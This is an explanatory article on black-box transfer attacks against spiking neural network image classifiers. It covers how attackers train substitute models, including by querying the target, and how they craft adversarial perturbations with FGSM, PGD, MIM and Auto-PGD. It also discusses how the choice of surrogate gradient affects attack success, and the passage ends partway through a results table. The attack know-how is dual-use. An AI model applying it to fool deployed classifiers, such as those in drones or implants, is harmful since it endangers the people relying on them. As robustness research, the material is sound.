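# Substitute-model black-box attacks on spiking neural networks

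## What are spiking networks, adversarial examples and black-box attacks?

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose neurons exchange binary pulses, called spikes, over a series of time steps. A neuron in a conventional network outputs a decimal number once per input, whereas a spiking neuron adds up its input over several steps, sending a 1 when the running total crosses a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Like conventional image classifiers, SNNs make mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. To compute a good alteration, an attacker normally wants the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An attacker without them can train a separate network, the substitute, compute the alteration on it, and send the altered input to the network under attack, the target. This method is called a transfer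 attack. It is one type of black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the target.

People build SNNs mostly to save energy. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, give two reasons for the saving. Because a spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1, multiplying its output by a weight reduces to reading that weight from memory. And because most neurons are silent at any given moment, a chip designed for spikes has much less data to move. The reported savings are large but vary between tasks. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, cite earlier work in which an SNN used 0.66 millijoules per image on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while a conventional network used 111, or 168 times as much. On small colour photographs the figures were 102 and 1,035 millijoules, a tenfold difference. Some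 comparisons also run the two kinds of network on different hardware. *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency* (2022) describes one between SNNs on Loihi, Intel's dedicated spiking chip, and conventional networks on ordinary processors, where part of the gain may come from the chip.

### The spiking neuron

The usual neuron in this field is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. Its state is a single number, the membrane potential U, which works as a leaky running total. In the form that Eshraghian and colleagues give, two lines describe it:

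U(t) = β·U(t−1) + W·X(t) − θ·S(t−1)

S(t) = 1 if U(t) > θ, otherwise 0

The first line is the update. The neuron keeps a fraction β of its previous potential (the leak), adds the current input X times the weight W, and subtracts the threshold θ if it fired one step earlier (the reset). The second line is the threshold test, and S is the spike. The example code in the same tutorial uses β = 0.9, W = 0.5 and θ = 1. With those values, a potential that starts at zero and a constant input of 1, the neuron does this:

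| Step | Kept from before | Input | Reset | Potential U | Spike S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.355 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.220 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.720 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.648 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.148 | 1 |

The neuron fires at steps 3 and 5. In a classifier, many layers of such neurons feed one another, and a common way to get the prediction is to count each output neuron's spikes and choose the class whose neuron fired most often.

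Papers use different reset rules and leak settings. The subtraction in the table is a soft reset, which keeps whatever potential was above the threshold. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a hard reset, which returns the potential to a fixed baseline after each spike. With a baseline of zero, the neuron in the table would reach only 0.95 at step 5 and would not spike. Setting β to 1 removes the leak and gives the plain integrate-and-fire neuron. Two SNNs with identical weights can therefore respond differently to the same image, so an attacker who builds a spiking substitute has to guess these settings as well as the layers.

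### Surrogate gradients

A small change in the input usually has no effect on a spike, but occasionally has a large one. Raising the constant input in the example from 1 to 1.02 increases every potential in the table slightly, but the spikes still fall at steps 3 and 5. Raising it to 1.1 brings the potential at step 2 to 1.045, so the first spike arrives one step earlier.

This makes training difficult. Networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the loss (a number measuring how wrong the output is) and works backwards through the layers, multiplying derivatives to find how each weight affected the loss. For a spiking neuron, one of those derivatives is that of the spike S with respect to the potential U. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) point out in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that this derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it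 is ill defined. When it is zero, the whole product is zero, so no learning signal passes back through the neuron.

The standard remedy is the surrogate gradient. In the forward pass, when the network computes its answer, nothing changes and the neurons emit ordinary 0s and 1s. In the backward pass only, the training program replaces the useless derivative with the value of a smooth or piecewise-linear function that peaks at the threshold. One common choice is a triangle, which for θ = 1 equals 1 − |U − 1| and never drops below zero. In the worked example it gives 0.5 at step 1, 0.95 at step 2 and 0.645 at step 3, where the true derivative is zero each time. The program then carries these values back through the layers and also back through the time steps, since each potential depends on the one before. (Other shapes are in use, and an attacker's choice among them turns out to matter a good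 deal.)

Neftci and colleagues described surrogate gradient training as descending a "virtual" smooth loss that is never computed. A later analysis, *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024), finds a firmer basis for the method in networks whose neurons fire at random, but concludes that surrogate gradients are generally not the gradients of any surrogate loss. They still train networks well. However, an attack on an SNN runs the same backward pass and continues it past the first layer to the pixels, and an approximation good enough for adjusting weights over many thousands of images may still point the wrong way for one particular image.

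The terms "surrogate gradient" and "substitute" are easy to confuse but unrelated. A surrogate gradient is a stand-in for one derivative inside a spiking network, while a substitute is a separate network that the attacker trains. Some papers call the substitute a "surrogate model", and Neftci and colleagues use "surrogate network" for a third thing, a smooth network that replaces the spiking one during training. An attack can involve both a substitute and surrogate gradients, because the attacker needs surrogate gradients to compute gradients on a substitute if it is a spiking network, though not if it is a conventional one.

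### Where the weights and the spikes come from

Developers produce a working SNN in two main ways. A directly trained SNN learns from scratch with surrogate gradients. A converted SNN starts from the weights of a trained conventional network and uses each neuron's firing rate to approximate the decimal number its conventional counterpart would have produced. The match is imperfect, and Xu and colleagues note that simply copying the weights lowers accuracy, so developers rebalance thresholds or fine-tune afterwards. Conversion also tends to require many time steps, which reduces the energy saving. According to Eshraghian and colleagues, further training with backpropagation can cut the number of steps by a factor of ten. Xu and colleagues call converted networks "transfer SNNs", a term unrelated to transfer attacks.

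An ordinary image contains no spikes, so it has to be converted into them. In direct coding, the pixel values enter the network unchanged. The first layer computes decimal outputs from them, which are the same at every time step, and the first spiking neurons turn these outputs into spikes. In Poisson coding, the usual kind of rate coding, a random generator converts each pixel into spikes before they enter the network, and brighter pixels produce spikes more often. A pixel at 0.7 of full brightness would produce about seven spikes in ten time steps, at different moments on each run.

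The choice of coding affects robustness figures. Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Rate Coding or Direct Coding*, attacked both kinds of network and found that those with Poisson coding kept up to roughly 20% higher accuracy. They explain that the random generator has no derivative, so the attacker must approximate one, which weakens the attack. If they are right, the higher accuracy reflects the difficulty of attacking the network through its gradients at least as much as the network's own strength. Researchers call this gradient masking, where a network appears robust because the attack's gradients are uninformative. Direct coding is less prone to this problem and is more accurate when there are few time steps. Xu and colleagues use it in all their experiments.

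Studies in this field often use four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 categories. ImageNet is harder, with much larger photographs in 1,000 categories, and fewer SNN studies use it. CIFAR10-DVS is a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, in which each pixel reports only changes in brightness. It is the only one of the four whose data are already a stream over time.

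### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is the answer to a maximisation problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, state it in the usual form. Given a network f, an image x and its correct label y, find the altered image x′ that makes the loss L as large as possible while staying close to x:

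maximise L(f(x′), y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most SNN papers measure distance with the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this budget lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels, a change people rarely notice.

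A small perturbation can cause a wrong answer because it can change every input value at once, and the many small effects on the loss add up. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and the attacker may shift each one in whichever direction raises the loss. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an SNN defence, uses a bound in which the change in loss, apart from a residual term, is at most the sum, over all the input values, of the size of each shift times the size of the loss's slope with respect to that value.

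Attacks on deep networks only approximate the solution to this maximisation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and returns the image to within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. Both can miss a better perturbation, so accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack with the same budget.

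These attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the network output one chosen wrong class. The word "target" on its own refers to the network under attack, whether or not the attack is targeted.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target's layers and weights and can therefore run backpropagation through it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, call this the "open-box" setting and object that most real systems do not release their internal configuration. The same may well be true of many deployed SNNs. Early commercial products often go into small devices close to where the data originate, and Eshraghian and colleagues list nerve implants, drones and robots among the applications. An attacker may be able to put an image in front of such a device's camera but have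 no way to read the weights off its chip.

A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target model's internals. In the strictest version, which Chen and colleagues call "no-box", the attacker has only labelled images of the kind the target classifies and cannot query the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on those images, uses any white-box method to create adversarial examples against it, and relies on the target making the same mistakes on them.

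In a query-based attack, the attacker feeds inputs to the target and uses its outputs to search directly for a perturbation. Chen and colleagues estimate slopes by moving one pixel value slightly up, then slightly down, and comparing the confidence scores, which takes two queries per value. For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 268,203 input values, a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients, so their method updates only a few pixels at a time. A CIFAR image would need 6,144 queries per gradient. The method does not require the target to have a usable derivative, which makes it an interesting check on spiking networks, although an output that changes in jumps can still make the estimate unreliable.

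Attackers can also combine the two approaches by querying the target to train the substitute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used 800 queries to label training data for substitutes of models hosted by Amazon and Google. The Amazon model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples crafted on its substitute, and the Google model misclassified 88.94%. This still counts as a transfer attack because the attacker computes the perturbation on the substitute.

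Papers differ in how much they assume a "black-box" attacker knows. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applies the term to attacks on remote classifiers whose model type, parameters and training data are all unknown. Jiang and colleagues train their substitute on the target's own dataset, with the same architecture and neuron parameters, so their attacker lacks little more than the weights. Because their attacker knows much more, the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

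### The measures

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked test inputs that the target still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share it gets wrong, and researchers normally count it only among inputs that the target classified correctly before the attack. Transfer rate is the attack success rate on one network when the examples were crafted on another. Xu and colleagues also compute robust accuracy only on images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so their curves start at 100%, while curves computed on all test images start at the network's ordinary test accuracy.

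Two training conditions serve as reference points. The vanilla baseline is the same network trained without a defence. Adversarial training, the most common defence, generates adversarial examples against the current network at each training step and trains the network on them. Jiang and colleagues report that their vanilla SNN, an 11-layer network of the VGG family, classifies 92.45% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 0.87% under white-box PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training with perturbations of only 2/255 raises accuracy under the same attack to 20.63% and lowers accuracy on clean images by a little over one percentage point.

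Jiang and colleagues' "vanilla" baseline may not be quite as undefended as the word implies, because they identify it with "REG/RAT", labels from an earlier regularised training scheme for SNNs.

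## How is an attack built on a substitute and sent to the target?

A transfer attack has six steps:

1. Choose a kind of network to serve as the substitute.
2. Train it on the target's task.
3. Compute a perturbation that raises the substitute's loss on an image.
4. Trim the perturbation so that the altered image stays within the budget ε and contains only valid pixel values.
5. Send the altered image to the target without further changes.
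6. Repeat this for many images and count the target's errors.

The attacker does not use the target in steps 3 and 4. Transfer attacks differ mainly in what the attacker knew when building the substitute and in how they computed the perturbation. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning*, adversarial examples often transfer between networks that perform the same task, even if their architectures or training sets differ. Transfer can still fail, and the attacker's main way to improve the odds is the choice of substitute.

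### What each kind of substitute assumes

The best-informed attacker copies the target's architecture and trains the copy from a different random seed. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images, so the copy ends up with different weights from the target even when everything else matches. For a spiking target, this attacker has to know the layers, the threshold, the leak, the reset rule and the number of time steps, and needs the training data. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker of this type. Someone who has only found a spiking camera in a drone is unlikely to know all this, but a researcher testing a defence does, and can use it to make the test harder.

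A conventional counterpart has layers arranged like the SNN's but uses ordinary neurons. The attacker needs training data for the task and a rough idea of a suitable architecture, but doesn't have to guess spiking settings or choose a surrogate gradient. Xu and colleagues attacked SNNs using several conventional networks as substitutes, including a VGG-16, a ResNet-20 and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

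If the target is an SNN converted from a conventional network, an attacker who obtains that original network has an early version of the target's weights. Xu and colleagues found that such pairs share most of their adversarial examples, and think the shared weights are the likely reason. The attack is still black-box in the sense that the attacker never reads the target's own weights, but it is much easier than an attack from an independently trained network.

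An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture and has no large training set can train a substitute on labels obtained by querying the target. The attacker must be able to submit inputs and read the returned labels, and needs a few realistic examples to start from.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues developed the standard version of this method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker sees only the class label for each query, not confidence scores. They tried querying the target with random Gaussian noise, but the resulting substitutes failed to learn. They think this is because noise doesn't represent the kind of input the target was trained on.

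Their solution, Jacobian-based data augmentation, builds new queries out of a few realistic images. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of each of a network's outputs with respect to each of its input values. The attacker labels the starting images by querying the target and trains a first substitute F on them. Then, for every image x in the set, the attacker creates one new image:

x_new = x + λ·sign(J_F(x)[O(x)])

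Here O(x) is the target's label for x, and J_F(x)[O(x)] is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for that label. The step size λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments. Each new image is shifted from x in a direction that changes the substitute's output, and the target's label for the new image helps to correct the substitute there. The attacker adds the new images to the set, queries the target for their labels, and retrains the substitute from scratch. Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

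Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online deep learning service, had trained for them without revealing the architecture. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81.20% accuracy. Another started from 100 digits the researchers handwrote on a laptop trackpad and reached 67.00%. When the examples were crafted with FGSM at a budget of 0.3, the MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of those from the first substitute and 78.72% of those from the second. This budget is nearly ten times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10. People can still read MNIST digits after a change this large because the digits are almost pure black and white, but the success rates do not apply to colour photographs at 8/255.

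Because of the doubling, long runs need many queries. Papernot and colleagues cut the number over ten rounds from 102,400 to 3,600 by augmenting only 400 randomly selected images per round after the third. They also reversed the sign of λ at intervals. With both changes, a substitute for one of their own networks gave the same label as the target on 82.90% of test images, compared with 78.01% with neither.

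A substitute can work without high accuracy. Against a traffic-sign classifier, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71.42%. The attacker needs a substitute whose loss rises in roughly the same directions as the target's around the images under attack, and a network can meet this condition even if it misclassifies many other images.

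The substitute's architecture mattered more. When Papernot and colleagues trained nine architectures against the same MNIST target, between 43.48% and 75.74% of the examples fooled the target at a budget of 0.4, though they describe the architecture's effect as limited. A copy of the target's own architecture produced the highest rate. They traced the largest drop to removing all the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. Any image classifier is likely to have such layers, so an attacker could avoid the worst choices without inside knowledge.

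### Can a substitute learn to match a spiking target?

The procedure needs derivatives only of the substitute, so the target can be any classifier that returns labels, including an SNN. In the same experiments, however, a decision tree was harder to match than four other types of classifier. Substitutes agreed with it on 62.75% of test images, compared with 78% to 82% for the others. Papernot and colleagues suggest this may be because the tree's output changes in jumps. A spiking network's output also changes in jumps, so it might be similarly hard to match.

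*Do Spikes Protect Privacy?* (Poursiami, Moshruba and Parsa, 2025) studies a different kind of attack, model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct training data from a network's answers. The attacker trains a substitute on the target's answers to random inputs and to images from a generator, a second network that learns to produce inputs the substitute assigns to a chosen class. The paper tests the attack on an SNN and a conventional network, each with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, which reach 97.67% and 97.71% accuracy on MNIST. The attacker could make up to 1.28 million queries.

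Fidelity and test accuracy measure how closely each substitute matched its target. Fidelity is 1 minus the mean absolute difference between the two networks' outputs on random inputs. Test accuracy is the share of real test digits that the substitute classifies correctly.

| Target | Substitute's fidelity on random inputs | Substitute's accuracy on real digits |
|---|---|---|
| SNN | 0.9541 | 19.88% |
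| Conventional network | 0.8929 | 68.13% |

On noise, the substitute matched the SNN more closely than it matched the conventional network, but its accuracy on real digits was little better than the 10% or so expected from guessing. The pattern was the same for a set of face photographs, where fidelity for the SNN was 0.9948 but accuracy was only 6.18%.

Poursiami and colleagues suggest that an SNN's decision boundaries are more fragmented, so a substitute can match them at random points and still fail to interpolate between structured images. That may be right, but the fidelity score is weak evidence for it. If the outputs are ten probabilities that add up to 1, a substitute that gave every class 0.1 for any input would score 0.82 against a target that always gave one class a probability of 1, and higher against a less certain target. If the SNN's outputs for different noise inputs were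 uncertain and similar to one another, a substitute could match them easily while learning almost nothing about digits. The failure of Gaussian-noise queries in the earlier work is consistent with this explanation.

The gap in test accuracy is harder to dismiss, since the conventional target faced the same attack. But Poursiami and colleagues did not craft adversarial examples on their substitutes, and the traffic-sign result suggests that a substitute's accuracy does not reliably predict how well such examples transfer. I would not rule out better results from Jacobian-based augmentation, which keeps its queries close to real images.

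### Computing the perturbation

Attackers usually craft adversarial examples on a substitute with one of four gradient attacks. In the formulas below, L is the substitute's loss, y is the correct label, and ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the image, meaning one slope per pixel value.

FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derives the use of the sign from a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the input values. If no value may change by more than ε, the score grows most when each value rises by ε if its weight is positive and falls by ε if its weight is negative. With n input values and an average absolute weight of m, the score then grows by ε·m·n.

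For a CIFAR image, with n = 3,072, a budget of 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, that comes to about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would raise some terms of the sum and lower others, so if all the weights had the same size, its typical effect would be about 0.017, or 55 times smaller. An adversarial perturbation can look like noise to a person, but it works because its signs match those of the weights, which is why an attacker needs a substitute.

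FGSM is exact for a linear model. In a deep network, the slopes change as the image moves, so one large step can overshoot. PGD recomputes the gradient after each of its smaller steps, whose size is α:

x(i) = P(x(i−1) + α·sign(∇L(x(i−1), y)))

The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget ε. After every step, the projection P brings the image back within the allowed limits. For the L∞ norm, P moves any pixel value more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. With a budget of 0.031, a pixel whose original value is 0.98 can therefore fall to 0.949 but rise only to 1.

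In one experiment, Xu and colleagues ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.031. A pixel pushed in the same direction at every step reaches the limit at the fourth step, and the remaining steps revise the direction of pixels whose slopes change sign. FGSM cannot exceed the budget, but it can push pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely available collection of attack code, describes clipping to this range as optional for FGSM. Without clipping, the attack could send the target an input with pixel values that no image file can contain.

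The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds a memory of earlier gradients:

g(i) = μ·g(i−1) + ∇L(x(i−1), y) / ‖∇L(x(i−1), y)‖₁

x(i) = clip(x(i−1) + (ε/T)·sign(g(i)))

T is the number of iterations, so the steps add up to at most ε. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute slopes, gives every gradient the same total size before it is added to the running sum g. The decay factor μ sets how much of that sum carries over to the next iteration. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's normalised slope is +0.4 at the first iteration and −0.1 at the second. PGD would decrease the pixel's value at the second iteration, but MIM would keep increasing it because the sum is still +0.3. This helps the attack get past small local peaks in the loss. When μ is 0, MIM becomes repeated FGSM with small steps.

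The result of PGD depends heavily on the step size, and a poor choice can make a weak network look strong. Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced to deal with this problem, adjusts the step size η as it goes:

z(k+1) = P(x(k) + η·sign(∇L(x(k), y)))

x(k+1) = P(x(k) + 0.75·(z(k+1) − x(k)) + 0.25·(x(k) − x(k−1)))

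The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second combines it with a quarter of the previous movement. η starts at 2ε, the full width of the range allowed for each pixel, so that early steps can explore widely. The program checks at fixed iterations whether to halve η. In a run of 100 iterations, these checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and η did not change at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image so far.

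Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD in white-box attacks on 43 defended conventional networks. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. In a transfer attack, the final gains in loss may come from peculiarities of the substitute that the target doesn't share, so an attack that is stronger on the substitute isn't necessarily stronger on the target.

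Cross-entropy can also work poorly when a network is almost certain of the correct class, because the gradient shrinks towards zero and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined, the gradient was exactly zero for nearly every input value, and PGD barely worked until they divided the model's raw output scores by a constant, which does not change the predicted class. An attacker can do the same to an overconfident substitute, or use the difference of logits ratio, a loss that Croce and Hein propose. This loss is minus the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the first and third highest scores overall. Scaling all the scores leaves it unchanged.

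### When the substitute spikes

A conventional substitute processes the image once, and backpropagation returns one slope per pixel. A spiking substitute with direct coding receives the same image at every time step. Each pixel therefore affects the loss through several routes, and by the chain rule its slope is the sum over all of them:

∇L(x) = ∂L/∂x(1) + ∂L/∂x(2) + … + ∂L/∂x(T)

Here x(t) is the copy of the image that enters at step t, and T is now the number of time steps. The attacker applies the sign function after adding up the terms. One perturbation has to serve for all the steps, because the attacker can change only the image and not its individual copies. (With event-camera data the input differs from step to step, so an attacker can keep the gradients separate and perturb each step in its own way.)

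A single neuron with no leak and a threshold of 1 illustrates the sum. It runs for four steps and receives two input values, 0.30 and 0.20, with weights of 1.0 and −0.5. Each step adds 0.30 × 1.0 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.20 to the potential, which rises through 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80, so the neuron never fires. If a spike would change the predicted class, the attacker wants to raise the potential.

With the triangular surrogate gradient, 1 − |U − 1|, the derivatives at the four steps are 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. If the loss rises by 1 per spike and the backward pass ignores the reset, the first copy of the input contributes 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.80 = 2.0 times the weights, because it is part of all four potentials. The second copy is part of only the last three and contributes 1.8, the third contributes 1.4, and the fourth 0.8. The total gradient is 6.0 times the weights, or (6.0, −3.0), and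 FGSM keeps only the signs, (+, −). Any positive surrogate gradient would give the same signs in a network with one neuron. In a deep network, the gradient sums contributions from many neurons, which can have opposite signs, so the shape of the surrogate gradient can affect the sign of the total.

### One perturbation, two targets

Suppose this neuron is the substitute and the budget is 0.05. The attacker raises the first input value and lowers the second, which changes (0.30, 0.20) to (0.35, 0.15). Both values lie between 0 and 1, so the projection leaves them unchanged. The substitute now gains 0.275 per step, reaches 1.10 at the fourth step, and fires.

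The attacker sends (0.35, 0.15) to two targets. Both are neurons of the same type, with different weights that the attacker doesn't know. The last two columns of the table give the smallest budget that makes each neuron fire, first along the substitute's direction (+, −) and then along the neuron's own gradient.

| Neuron | Weights | Potential before | Potential after | ε needed, substitute's direction | ε needed, own gradient |
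|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Target A | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.84 | 1.08 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Target B | (0.5, 0.45) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.0105 |

Target A fires, which is the error the attacker wanted. Its weights differ from the substitute's but have the same signs, so the attacker has found exactly the perturbation a white-box FGSM attack on A would have used.

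Target B does not spike. Because its second weight is positive, lowering the second input value removes 0.09 from the potential over four steps, cancelling nearly all of the 0.10 added by raising the first. An attacker who could see B's weights would raise both values, to (0.35, 0.25), and bring the potential to 1.15.

B survives the transfer attack, but a white-box attacker could defeat it with a smaller change than the other target needs. Its potential on the original input is 0.96, the closest of the three to the threshold, and a budget of about 0.0105 along its own gradient is enough to make it fire. Along the substitute's direction, the attacker needs 0.2, about 19 times as much.

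At ε = 0.2, the input is (0.50, 0.00) and B's potential is exactly 1.00. B fires under the rule that Xu and colleagues use, in which reaching the threshold is enough. Under the stricter rule in the earlier worked example, the attacker needs a slightly larger ε. The second value is already at the bottom of the valid range, so at ε = 0.25 clipping keeps it at 0.00. The input is then (0.55, 0.00) and the potential is 1.10, whereas the unclipped input, (0.55, −0.05), would give only 1.01. Clipping helps the attacker here because lowering the second value reduces B's potential.

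### Sending the examples and counting errors

The attacker submits the finished images and does not adjust them based on the target's response. Saving them as ordinary image files rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 already produces values at those levels, but an iterative attack can produce values between them, and rounding can then weaken it slightly. Experiments that pass unrounded values directly from the substitute to the target avoid this loss.

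Xu and colleagues measured transfer rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, spread evenly over the ten classes, that both networks classified correctly before the attack. They calculated the rate over all attacked images, whether or not the adversarial examples fooled the substitute. A low rate can therefore mean that the perturbations did not transfer, or that the attack was already weak on the substitute. Reporting the success rate on the substitute as well makes it possible to distinguish the two. In the traffic-sign experiment, Papernot and colleagues had success rates above 98.98% on their substitutes and between 64.24% and 69.03% on the target, so nearly all the examples that failed on the target had fooled the substitute.

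The choice of images also affects the figure. Papernot and colleagues attacked all 10,000 MNIST test images, including those the target already got wrong. The Amazon model classified 92.17% of clean images correctly, so as much as eight points of its 96.19% error rate under attack may be errors it would have made without the perturbation.

Xu and colleagues ran FGSM, PGD, MIM and Auto-PGD for every pair of networks and kept the highest of the four rates. No single attack was always best. MIM transferred best from a directly trained spiking VGG-16 to a conventional VGG-16, and Auto-PGD transferred best in the opposite direction. Taking the maximum is sensible for measuring how vulnerable a target is, but an attacker who cannot query the target would have to choose one attack without knowing which would do best, and could expect a somewhat lower rate.

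## How much do the gradients of a spiking substitute matter?

An attacker with a spiking substitute must choose a surrogate gradient for the backward pass, and this choice can matter more than the perturbation budget ε. When Xu and colleagues ran a white-box attack on an undefended spiking VGG-16, the attack fooled the network on 33.3% of images at ε = 0.0062 with the best of seven surrogate gradients, but on only 17.4% with the worst, even at five times the budget (ε = 0.031).

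### Why a function can train well and attack badly

Training can work despite many errors in the gradient. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which SNNs trained well with surrogate gradients of several different shapes. Each update averages over a batch of images, so errors on different images can partly cancel, and later updates can correct a bad one. The weights also adapt to whichever surrogate gradient the developer uses. By contrast, an attacker works on one image, takes one step or a few dozen, and cannot change the weights.

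FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a function can get the gradient's size badly wrong without harming the attack, but a wrong sign moves the pixel a full step in the wrong direction.

The four functions below are common choices. Here d is the membrane potential minus the threshold, and a and b are adjustable constants.

- Arctangent: 1 / (1 + π²d²)
- Piecewise linear: max(0, 1 − |d|), the triangle from the earlier examples
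- Piecewise exponential: (1/a)·e^(−b|d|)
- Fast sigmoid: 1 / (1 + (1 + |d|)²)

Xu and colleagues print the piecewise-exponential function with the exponential in the denominator, which would make it grow with distance from the threshold. The form above shrinks, as their description requires. Their fast sigmoid function, which peaks at 0.5, differs from the exact derivative of the fast sigmoid curve d / (1 + |d|). That derivative is 1 / (1 + |d|)² and peaks at 1.

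With a = b = 1, the functions give these values:

| Function | d = 0 | d = ±0.5 | d = ±1 | d = ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 1 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Piecewise linear | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Piecewise exponential | 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fast sigmoid | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The functions differ most importantly in how much weight they give to neurons far from the threshold. For a neuron at d = −1, the arctangent gives 9% of its peak value and the fast sigmoid gives 40%, although a small change to the image is unlikely to make that neuron fire.

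Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, describe the resulting trade-off. A sharp function approximates the spike's true behaviour closely, but most of its values are zero or nearly zero, so the gradient vanishes before it reaches the pixels. A flat function lets the gradient reach the pixels, but the gradient may no longer match how the loss changes.

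A small example shows how a flat function can reverse a sign. One pixel value feeds four neurons, each through a weight of 1 and with a threshold of 1. Neuron A has a potential of 0.95, and its spike would raise the loss by 1. The other three have a potential of 0, and each of their spikes would lower the loss by 1. If the attacker raises the pixel value by 0.06, A fires and the others stay silent, so the loss rises by 1. The correct sign is therefore positive. The surrogate gradients give these slopes:

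| Function | From A | From the other three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | +0.98 | −0.28 | +0.70 |
| Piecewise linear | +0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| Piecewise exponential | +0.95 | −1.10 | −0.15 |
| Fast sigmoid | +0.48 | −0.60 | −0.12 |

With the piecewise-exponential or fast-sigmoid function, the attacker would lower the pixel value to no effect, because the three neurons far from threshold together contribute more to the gradient than the only neuron that can fire.

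The piecewise-linear function would fail if every neuron in a layer were at least 1 away from the threshold, because it would return zero for all of them and no gradient would reach the pixels. The arctangent would still return small values, which are enough to give the gradient at each pixel a sign.

### Seven functions on undefended networks

Xu and colleagues tested these four functions and three others using white-box Auto-PGD. The sigmoid function is low and wide, erfc is a bell curve with an adjustable width, and the rectangle is constant within a window around the threshold and zero outside it. Only the network's backward pass changed between runs, so its output for any given input stayed the same.

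On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they attacked a converted VGG-16, a directly trained VGG-16 and a directly trained SEW ResNet-18, a network with connections that skip over layers. From each of these datasets, they used 1,000 images, balanced across the classes, that the network classified correctly before the attack. On ImageNet, they used 2,000 images and two spiking versions of ResNet-18. They tested five evenly spaced budgets from 0.0062 to 0.031 (about 1.6/255 to 8/255).

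The table gives attack success rates from the latest version of the paper. The CIFAR-10 columns use ε = 0.031. The ImageNet column is for the SEW ResNet-18 and uses a smaller budget, ε = 0.0062, because the attack succeeds with nearly every function at the largest budget.

| Function | Directly trained VGG-16 | Converted VGG-16 | SEW ResNet-18 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 79.7% |
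| Erfc | 90.6% | 93.1% | 92.2% | 69.9% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 72.5% |
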